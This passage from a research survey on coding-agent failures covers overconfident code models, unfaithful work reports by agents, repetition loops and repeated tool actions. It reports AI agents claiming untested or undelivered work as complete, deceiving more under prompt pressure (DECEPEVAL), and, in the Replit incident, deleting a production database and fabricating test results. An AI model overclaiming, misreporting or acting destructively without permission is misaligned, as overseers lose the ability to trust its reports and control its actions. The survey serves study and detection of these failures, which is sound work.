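Stating the rule raised every score, so the models adjusted somewhat. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They would have done better by never answering, so they were still badly overconfident. When the questions didn't state a rule, the check lowered every model's plain accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

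Changing the reward in training is a stronger intervention than adding a rule to the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training can improve how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and that models with only 4 billion parameters can do as well as frontier models on this measure. Different rewards can therefore change behaviour, but it is less certain that new benchmark scores would lead developers to adopt them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains only when the prompt names a penalty would still guess in ordinary use.

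### Why an agent guesses when it could look

Kalai and colleagues point out that even with search tools, pass/fail scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds no confident answer. That incentive doesn't explain why an agent would guess without searching when it could have found the answer. A lookup usually raises the chance of passing and loses no points, so if scoring were the only influence, an unsure agent would search. Yet the models that Spira and colleagues ran in a coding agent often skipped the search and named the wrong owner.

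One possible reason is that the model treats the project's name as known, so nothing prompts it to search. Another is that a wrong guess during a run need not lower the reward. If an install fails, the agent can try another name, and a reward based on the final tests is the same either way. Both reasons are inferences, and neither explains why a small change in the wording of a request affected searching so much. Whatever the cause, an agent that searches only when unsure needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

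### Confidence and abstention in code models

Small code models can give failing programs probabilities as high as those they give passing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. The average probability that each model gave to the tokens of its programs was nearly always above 0.9, whether the programs passed or failed. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many different libraries, CodeLlama averaged 0.943 on passing programs and 0.956 on failing ones.

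They also tried 23 other uncertainty scores on the two simpler sets. They measured each by the chance that it is higher for a random failing program than for a random passing one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. None exceeded 0.70 on this measure for any model. Accepting only the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's programs raised its pass rate from 46% to 66% on MBPP+, a set of introductory problems. On BigCodeBench, none of the most confident tenth passed, so a threshold that raises the pass rate on one kind of task can lower it on another.

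In a talk, Vempala argues that penalising "I don't know" during training destroys calibration. Results from two code models are mixed. Instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92, but did not clearly change how well confidence separated failing programs from passing ones. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its separation score improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

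Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and said that mistakes carried a high penalty and "I don't know" carried none. OpenCoder still wrote a program about the sum of two squares when the task concerned their difference. They give only this example and no failure rate, so it shows only that the instruction can fail. None of the models had tools, and a failing program may contain an ordinary bug rather than an invented name. Larger models inside agents could behave differently.

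Two other studies report better results. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) rescales the confidence of two 7-billion-parameter models and reports over 70% accuracy on MBPP+ when they answer 80% of the tasks. With CodeLlama's 46% pass rate above, even perfect selection could reach only 57.5%, so either the set-ups differ or the figure doesn't apply to both models. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measures how far generated solutions differ in meaning. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, its best score had a correlation of −0.62 with partial success on the tests, compared with −0.24 for semantic entropy, an established measure.

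Methods that compare several answers can miss invented package names. When a model gives the same invented name in all ten attempts, the agreement looks like confidence, and only a check outside the model will reveal the error.

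## False reports of finished or tested work

Agents also make things up about their own work. When an agent finishes the "summarise" button, its closing message usually lists what it changed and which checks passed, and a developer who didn't follow the run has little other information about what happened. An agent's *work report* is this account of what it changed, ran and established. A work report is *unfaithful* if the run's records contradict or fail to support at least one of its claims.

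### Flawed work, unsupported claims, fabrication and deception

Suppose the button works on short articles but fails on long ones because the text API rejects them. If the agent tried two short articles and reports exactly that, the work is flawed but the report is honest. If it reports that the button works on every article, its two tests don't support the claim. If it reports testing 20 articles, it has made up tests. Calling a report deceptive requires evidence that the agent had information contradicting it, such as an error from a long article it tried before reporting that the button works on every article.

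Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, a benchmark of deception by agents, count behaviour as deceptive only if it meets five conditions:

1. External evidence can settle the fact in question.
2. The agent obtained the relevant information before it wrote its final report.
3. The report, or a file the recipient will see, materially contradicts the fact.
4. The contradiction could mislead the recipient about the state of the task or what to do next.
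5. Ordinary reasoning mistakes, coding mistakes and infrastructure failures don't explain it, and the agent didn't disclose the failure.

A bug that only a hidden test would reveal therefore doesn't count if the agent accurately reports the tests it ran. Claiming a test run that never happened counts, because the agent's history contains no such run. Under these rules, most fabricated test runs are also deception.

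The second condition establishes only that the information was in the model's input. The model may not have taken it into account, especially in a long run. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but their judge assesses only visible behaviour and is instructed not to infer hidden reasoning. A positive verdict is therefore good evidence that the agent's report did not match what it had seen, but much weaker evidence that it intended to mislead.

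One test run used a function from Tornado, a Python web framework. The function should write a header parameter as `key=value`, or as the name alone if it has no value, but the code had the two cases swapped. Claude Opus 5 found the mistake and proposed the right fix. It then ran the visible tests, which all passed because none of them exercised the faulty code. It never changed the file, yet it reported that the implementation was complete and all tests had passed. The prompt included a warning that only a status of "Completed" would count. With an ordinary prompt, the agent truthfully reported that it hadn't delivered the change.

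Xu and colleagues cite a July 2025 article in The Register about an earlier incident that attracted wide attention. A user of the coding platform Replit reported that its agent had deleted a production database without permission and fabricated data and test results to hide failures. That the agent meant to hide them is the user's interpretation, but the false results would have been just as harmful without that intent.

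### Claims that users caught

Most unfaithful reports in ordinary development are less dramatic. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It started with 1,221 passages that a survey of sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error.

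This left 395 claims from 297 cases. An admission is weak evidence by itself, because an agent may also agree with a user who is wrong, so the researchers compared each claim with the run's records. They couldn't tell from the records what had happened for 56 claims. Two authors independently sorted the other 339 into 11 subtypes. Their agreement was good but not perfect, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

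| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | An agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and promised the user all of them, but the page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-dos when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence, though its checks hadn't isolated that component |
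| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

In 110 of the claims classed as overstated success, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that the code didn't provide under some condition. In the remaining 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, which started in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

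Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. So in this collection, agents that made unfaithful reports had typically done real work but overstated it. The collection includes only claims that a user challenged and an agent conceded, so the shares could differ among false claims that nobody noticed.

### "Done" and "deployed and healthy"

In one case, the user wanted changes added to an existing *pull request*, a proposal to merge one line of development (a *branch*) into another. The agent merged the changes, and the merged code passed 225 tests. The agent then pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project. The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project, so it did not receive the changes.

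The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent inspected the pull request and pushed again, this time using the pull request's branch name, but the conflicts remained. It eventually found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It added the fork as a destination, pushed the merged version there and confirmed that the pull request pointed to it and could be merged. All 225 test results were real, but they didn't show where the code had been pushed. Looking at the pull request would have revealed the problem immediately.

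In another case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". But the healthy result included the identifier of an older *commit*, or saved version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process, which didn't contain the fix, was still running and the new build hadn't started.

This second case also shows why the last of Xu and colleagues' conditions matters. The result included the older commit's identifier, so the agent had evidence that contradicted its report. But the published account doesn't rule out that the agent overlooked the identifier, which would be an ordinary mistake. The report was clearly unfaithful, but it may not have been deception.

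Yang and colleagues also measured how much work followed such reports. Handling a problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.57). The recorded time understates the delay because it leaves out the time users took to read, test and reply. Both figures also include finishing or repairing the work, not all of which was caused by the false report. The agent would have had to push to the fork, for example, even if its first report had been honest.

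In these cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Broken software also annoys users, so the false reports account for only part of the difference.

### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

Cases that users caught can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 other sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they excluded reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, 435 remained. One author checked every report against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

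The 37% is the share of reports that were unfaithful, not the share of finished tasks that were broken. A wrong count of to-dos is enough to make a report unfaithful, even if the code is perfect. The standard wasn't unusually harsh, though, because a missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. The total also includes reports with unresolved claims, which if anything lowers the percentage.

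The sample is also limited to developers of public projects who chose to log their sessions, and these early adopters may not resemble developers in companies. Taking one report per session gives less weight to sessions with many reports. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They also did not compare the agents' reports with reports by human developers, who presumably sometimes overstate their work too.

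Some other studies report much higher rates because they count only failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they explicitly recorded an outcome. They used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always record success when they finish.

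Newer models can do better, as *CodeActionBench* (2026) found when agents controlled robots by writing code. OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts and correctly reported failure in 70.0%. Two systems with Anthropic's Opus models claimed success in 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts, and correctly reported failure in 36.8% and 29.3%. In the rest, the agents gave no verdict, sometimes because their budget ran out. Moving a robot arm is very different from editing a website, so these rates may not apply to ordinary software work.

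### Reports that admit failure

A report of failure seems more trustworthy than a report of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had five models build or improve other agents. They checked the final reports from two groups of tasks against each run's actions, files and feedback. They counted a report as unsupported only if these records contradicted it, which is a stricter rule than Yang and colleagues used. Poor results on later tests that the model hadn't seen didn't count against the report.

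| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had been spread at random across the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the 40 confident ones would have been about 1.6%. The pattern is partly due to "everything works" being easier to contradict than "some of this doesn't work". Still, the result supports checking claims of completion first.

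Most of the 40 confident reports proved accurate in the comparison, but the work could still be poor, because a report can accurately describe tests that cover very little. In the group where models built a new agent from scratch, the best model averaged only 19.1 out of 100 on the unseen tests.

Six of the nine contradicted reports came from that group, and in four of them the model vouched for code whose final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving. The previous round's feedback had shown scores of 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and no matching citations. The Qwen3.6 report is the stronger candidate for deception under Xu and colleagues'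 conditions, because the contrary evidence was explicit.

Wang and colleagues also describe a report by GPT-5.5 that covered real improvements from its fourth round of work. But the benchmark had kept the third round, which had the highest practice score, and in that version the relevant file was the same as when the model started. As with "deployed and healthy", the report did not match the delivered work.

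### What causes unfaithful reports

Pressure in the prompt is the cause with the most direct experimental support. Xu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, one with routine instructions and one that added a threat, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. Across nine models, the average rate of deception on coding tasks rose from 9.7% with routine instructions to 37.3% with added pressure. The rates ranged from 1.6% (GPT 5.6-Sol) to 22.2% (Claude Sonnet 5) with routine instructions, and from 10.7% (GLM 5.3-Flash) to 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 5) with added pressure. Another language model judged the runs, and it agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

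However, some of the added instructions come close to requesting a false report. In one security task, the prompt included an instruction to mark the ticket as completed, although the agent couldn't confirm that it had revoked the leaked key. The increase therefore reflects obedience as well as a tendency to deceive. In a separate experiment on tool use, combining more kinds of pressure lowered Claude Opus 5's rate of deception from 58.7% to 19.3%, while its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model seems to detect heavy-handed pressure better than a single incentive. The rates with routine instructions are more informative about everyday use, and they show that agents also make false reports without added pressure.

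A second proposed cause is the pass/fail reward in training, which ignores the agent's closing message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business software and found that it almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. Faulty code produced error messages, but bad business decisions usually did not. The paper suggests that training on tests and error messages teaches models to treat code that runs as a finished task. This fits the many cases in which agents treated an intermediate result as proof, and resembles the argument that pass/fail scoring rewards guessing. But the explanation remains a conjecture, because none of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with different rewards. Yang and colleagues propose such an experiment as future work.

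A third possibility is that training teaches agents to sound confident. Developers can use a language model's verdicts on an agent's work as rewards, and confident wording may earn better verdicts. To test whether judges are swayed, Advani had five models read transcripts of customer-service agents and judge whether each task was complete. Advani measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

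Three of the judges also rated transcripts with confident completion language as more complete than transcripts that admitted failure. That difference alone isn't a mistake, because an admission is good evidence of failure. But four of the five judges did slightly better when Advani removed the closing message, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 improving from 0.576 to 0.640. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style also changed the judges' verdicts in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Confident language does sway these judges, but it can't be the main reason they fail, because they still did poorly without it. The judges were fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

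There is only indirect evidence on whether this weakness makes coding agents overclaim. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the results of tool calls. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Training against a judge can therefore produce this behaviour, but current coding agents may have acquired it in another way.

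Lost history is the least tested explanation. If compression drops a failed test from the history, the model can't report the failure without running the test again. If the summary leaves out which version was tested, the model could also confuse versions. Both problems are plausible, but none of these studies compared reports written from full and compressed histories of the same run. Lost history is also unlikely to explain every false report, since some occurred under routine instructions even though Xu and colleagues limited their coding tasks to 36 tool calls.

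### Automatic checking with FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims in a report and compare each one with the records that precede it. It returns a verdict with supporting evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

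| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. These figures imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of them and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones, while the baseline missed nearly 200 unfaithful claims.

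In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline didn't. In another report, FaithDetector flagged the claim that an install command had created a lockfile, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

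The scores are impressive, but they depend on Yang and colleagues' own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. Their comparison also doesn't establish whether the categories or another part of the procedure made the difference. They recommend using the detector to support a human reviewer. Using it as a reward in training would be riskier, since agents might learn to write claims that it misses.

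### What a reader can check

When an agent reports that tests pass, the first thing to check is the command output. The trajectory should contain a test command *after* the last edit, because any earlier run tested code that has since changed. The output should also be complete. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that began "Checked 236 files" and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

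A reader can check an agent's claims about its edits against the *diff*, which lists every line that changed. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the tooltip component and never displayed it. Another reported that all changes to a form were in place, but the page had a second set of controls that the agent hadn't touched. The diff alone wouldn't reveal the second mistake, so the reader also has to compare the diff with the original request.

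When a change should be live, the reader needs the identifier of the running version. If it doesn't match the commit that contains the fix, a healthy service is no evidence that the fix works. For a pull request, the reader can check whether the latest commit is the one the agent tested. For the "summarise" button, a developer could compare the live version with the tested one, then open a long article on the live site and press the button.

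Checking every sentence this carefully would use up much of the time an agent saves. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on claims that determine what someone will accept, merge or deploy. They also suggest that agents state which version they tested, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. For the plugin that hung, an honest report would have been that it started successfully with a simulated client but nobody had yet tried it with the real one. Nobody has tested whether such reports lead developers to make better decisions. An agent could avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues propose that evaluations also penalise excessive hedging.

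## Text that repeats without end

Sometimes a model generates the same line, block of code or train of thought again and again until a limit cuts it off. While working on the "summarise" button, for example, the model might write one `else if` branch for each error the text API can return, then keep adding branches long after it has covered them all.

This repetition happens within a single output, which is everything the model generates after receiving a prompt and before it returns control to the harness. An agent that keeps making the same tool call has a different problem, since each of its outputs ends normally.

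### Repetition that belongs in the code

Good code can be very repetitive. A table of test cases may have 40 lines that differ only in the input and the expected result, but each line adds a case and the table ends. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured repetition in the reference solutions to two sets of short Python tasks. Only 0.5% of the lines were exact repeats, but about 11% were near-copies of another line. Similar lines are therefore a poor sign of trouble. A better sign is that the extra copies add nothing the task needs and the output doesn't end by itself.

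Duplicated functions are also a separate problem from endless repetition. An agent that writes the same date-formatting function into three files still ends each output properly. It may never have opened the file with the first copy. The duplicates make the project harder to maintain.

### How a loop sustains itself

Training text is full of lists, tables and refrains, so a model learns that patterns in its input tend to continue. That input includes the model's own output so far, so once it has written a line, it is more likely to write that line again at a similar point. A second copy makes a third more likely, and the probability can climb until any other continuation is unlikely.

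Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, described this feedback in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly sampled ones, the phrase became more probable with each repetition.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more closely by giving a model with 750 million parameters up to 100 copies of a sentence in a row and recording the probability of each word. After a single copy, over 90% of the words were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities then rose almost steadily before levelling off. They rose faster for sentences that were likely from the start. This matters because the sentences a model generates tend to be ones to which it assigns a high probability.

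Random sampling can let the model leave the loop. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token (equivalent to a temperature of zero), removes that chance. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens and counted a loop if a phrase occurred at least three times in a row at the end. Greedy decoding ended in a loop in 73.66% of outputs, compared with 0.22% for plain sampling and 0.28% for human text.

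### How long a loop lasts

Let $q$ be the probability that one cycle of a loop leads to another. The chance of at least $k$ further cycles is $q^k$, so the expected number of further cycles is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} q^k=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

On average, the model repeats itself once more at $q=0.5$, 99 more times at $q=0.99$, and 999 more times at $q=0.999$.

The same formula shows why temperature matters so much. Suppose each cycle has one point where the model can leave the loop, with a single alternative token. The expected number of further cycles then equals the odds of repeating, and a temperature of $T$ raises those odds to the power $1/T$. If $q$ is 0.9 at temperature 1, the model makes 9 further cycles on average. At temperature 0.5 it makes 81, and with greedy decoding it never stops.

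A constant $q$ is a simplification, since the probability rises as the copies accumulate, which makes a loop much easier to escape early on. If $q$ is 0.5 for the first further cycle, 0.8 for the second, 0.95 for the third and 0.99 after that, half of all loops end at once. But 38% reach the 0.99 stage, and the average across all loops is still about 39 further cycles.

A longer cycle also gives the model more chances to break out of the loop. If a line has 30 tokens and the model repeats each with probability 0.99, it repeats the whole line with probability $0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$ and averages fewer than three further cycles. Averaging 99 cycles requires a probability of about 99.97% per token, so a loop is likely to last only if every token's probability is very close to 1.

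### Loops in generated code

Liu and colleagues tested 19 open code models from 2023 and early 2024 with greedy decoding. On the Python tasks, 1.3% to 35.7% of lines were exact repeats, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% in the reference solutions. Of the 10,399 repetitive programs they collected, 89.9% reached the token limit. The limit was only 512 tokens, but the tasks called for short functions. Outside benchmarks, users of code-completion tools also complained about repetition.

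Exact copies are the easiest kind of repetition to detect. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* that most repetition in generated code keeps the structure and changes the content. In one example, CodeLlama wrote a chain of `elif` branches (Python's version of `else if`), each with a different condition. The probability of the word `elif` rose with each branch. Python's grammar allows any number of branches, so a grammar check doesn't flag the repetition, and a search for duplicate lines could miss it too.

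### Loops in reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that looping had become less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but returned with reasoning models. Their training examples often backtrack and recheck earlier steps, and the models can repeat this behavior in a loop.

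Pipis and colleagues tested open models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. If the small model had learned perfectly from the large one, it would loop no more often, so the researchers point to errors in learning as a key cause.

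They explain how such errors can lead to loops. Suppose the training examples take a useful next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Going back is now the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. More generally, if the training examples go back with probability $p$ and the model can't distinguish $n$ steps, going back wins whenever

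$$p>\frac{1-p}{n}$$

A small model that the team trained on an artificial path-finding task got stuck in this way. In one real example that also fits, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a puzzle formed its two-letter words. When QwQ-32B continued from the text just before the final loop, also with greedy decoding, it made substantial progress. A coding model that can't find a bug may be in a similar position, since it can always restate the error message.

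When one in a thousand training examples for the path-finding task was an endless loop, the model behaved normally at first, but once it started to loop, the probability that it would continue rose towards 1. Xu and colleagues had measured the same effect in 2022.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that before a reasoning model repeats a sentence word for word, it often restates the same idea in different words, in a cluster of sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". These sentences are an early warning sign, and they tend to appear when the model has reached an impasse and keeps retrying instead of stopping.

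### How often reasoning models loop

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. They also tested the models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA). The table shows the share of responses that looped with reasoning switched on.

| Model | LoopBench | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA |
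|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.00% | 6.67% | 7.50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.72% | 0% | 1.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.71% | 0% | 0% |

The two frontier models, both from 2025 and since replaced, looped only on tasks designed to cause looping. Nearly all of their loops were repeated digits, and each model repeated statements in about two of the 700 tasks. None of the tasks involved software work, so the results show that strong models can still loop, but not how often they do so while coding.

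The evidence on model size is mixed. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and size. In their data, the looping rate falls from 62% to 50% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the distilled Qwen model, but it stays around 30% for Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

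*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (Chiarotto, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems unrelated to radio astronomy. Each model wrote a program, received any error messages and tried again. Endless thinking that produced no code accounted for 20% of the remaining errors for Qwen3-4B and 23% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These are shares of errors, not of all attempts, so Qwen3-Coder-Next may not have looped more often. It also isn't especially small, with 80 billion parameters, although it uses only 3 billion at a time.

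### Remedies that change how the model picks tokens

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, and most providers of open reasoning models recommend a setting high enough to avoid loops. But it doesn't correct what the model has learned. In the path-finding task, a temperature of 1 made loops much rarer, but the model's paths were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted even at that temperature. A higher temperature also makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, which can turn prose into nonsense and break a program.

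A *repetition penalty* lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. This can work for prose but works poorly for code, because a correct program has to reuse brackets, equals signs and its own variable names. Suppose the penalty cuts a token's odds by a factor of ten. A closing bracket that the model rated at 90% falls to 47%, so the model gets it wrong more than half the time. A token in an established loop falls only from 99.9% to 99%, so the penalty damages ordinary code more than it disrupts the loop. The model may also call a function that doesn't exist if the penalty pushes it away from the name of one it has already defined.

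Dong and colleagues compared several remedies on CodeLlama-7B. The first two columns show results on 1,024 pieces of real code chosen because they cause loops, and the last column shows results on HumanEval.

| Method | Output ended by itself | Code compiled | HumanEval tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 76.9% | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| Repetition penalty | 82.8% | 39.5% | 9.2% |
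| Repetition dropout | 0% | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Grammar-based penalty | 88.9% | 63.8% | 32.5% |

The repetition penalty ended most of the loops, often by stopping in the wrong place, but it also eliminated more than two thirds of the model's correct HumanEval solutions. Dong and colleagues' own method, the grammar-based penalty, tracks the grammatical structure of the code and lowers scores only for tokens that would continue a repeated structure, by a further 10% with each repetition. It was the only remedy that also improved the HumanEval score. However, CodeLlama is an old model, and independent tests on newer ones would be more convincing.

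### Training and limits

Other researchers have tried to remove the model's tendency to repeat. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text-recognition models, argues from earlier research that repetition isn't solely a fault in how software picks tokens. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data. They reduced loops by making the model pay less attention to repeated words during training. This method, listed as "repetition dropout" in the table, did worse on code than no remedy.

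DITTO, a training method that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2022, shows the model artificial loops and trains it to give each new copy of a sentence half the probability of the one before. With greedy decoding, repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85% of the output, and the model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Unlike a blanket penalty on repetition, DITTO leaves the model free to reuse names and set phrases. The tests covered only encyclopaedia text and news summaries, so they don't show whether DITTO would suppress legitimate repetition in a table of test cases.

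A limit on output length works with any model, but it only reduces the wasted output. The task remains unfinished, and a low limit also cuts off valid long outputs. Output from before the loop may still be usable. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that finds and removes repetition in finished code, and it roughly tripled the share of programs that passed their tests compared with greedy decoding alone, so many of the outputs must have contained a nearly complete solution.

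A harness could also stop a loop before it reaches the limit. Duan and colleagues predict loops of statements from changes in a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models can't access. Counting repeated lines works without that access, but a strict rule would also interrupt a long table of test cases. Whoever stops the loop should probably delete the repeated text before trying again, because any copies left in the conversation make further repetition more likely.

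## Actions repeated without progress

A coding agent can also repeat itself from one step to the next, for example by rerunning a failed build without changing anything. A limit on output length doesn't help here.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give this failure an exact definition. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. A function $\kappa$ puts each call into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of arguments don't count. The signature of a step is $x_t=(\kappa(a_t),o_t)$, and

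$$s_t=\mathbf{1}\big[\,x_t\in\{x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}\}\,\big]$$

The score $s_t$ is 1 if an earlier step has the same signature and 0 otherwise. A step that scores 1 is a *looping action*, and the *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one. The two observations must match byte for byte, but the earlier step can be anywhere in the run.

In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the coordinates 3,0 each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are looping actions. The agent marked the server later in the run.

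### Hard cases

The definition doesn't consider what happened between the two matching steps. Suppose an agent reruns a *flaky* test, one that sometimes fails by chance. The rerun isn't a looping action if the test passes, but it is if the test fails again with the same output, even though a second failure is evidence that the fault is real. Polling a server causes the same problem. An agent waiting for a deployment might request its status five times and get "pending" each time. The last four requests are looping actions, but the agent had no other way to find out whether the deployment had finished.

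Rereading an unchanged file counts as a looping action, even if compression has removed its contents from the prompt and the agent needs them again. It doesn't count if the file has been edited since the last read, because the contents have changed. A test run after an edit can still count as a repeat under the definition. This happens if the agent changes the button's code and the same test fails with the same output, even though the run showed that the edit didn't work.

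The definition also misses some unproductive cycles. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes "non-progressive iteration", in which an agent keeps editing the same piece of code with trivial differences, such as a renamed variable, while the defect remains. Each edit is a different call, so none counts as a looping action. The test runs between the edits count only if their output is identical, and many test programs print the time taken, so the output can differ even when the failure is the same.

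A looping action therefore repeats an earlier result, which doesn't prove that the action was wasted. Looser definitions also have problems. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicate calls, such as calls to the same tool with different arguments that return the same result. With the full history, near-duplicates were more common in tasks the model solved.

### How often agents loop

Most of the measurements in *DeLoop* come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into small interactive environments. The agent calls functions made for the problem, such as the search for unvisited servers, and then submits an answer, without writing a program. As in repository work, it has to act, read the result and keep track of what it has done. But it has no project to edit or test suite to run, and each task allows only 30 rounds.

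The harness also compressed the history much more aggressively than in normal use, summarising it once it exceeded 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 for the Gemini models. A coding agent may work with 100,000 tokens or more. The table shows the loop rates.

| Model | Full history | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
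| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

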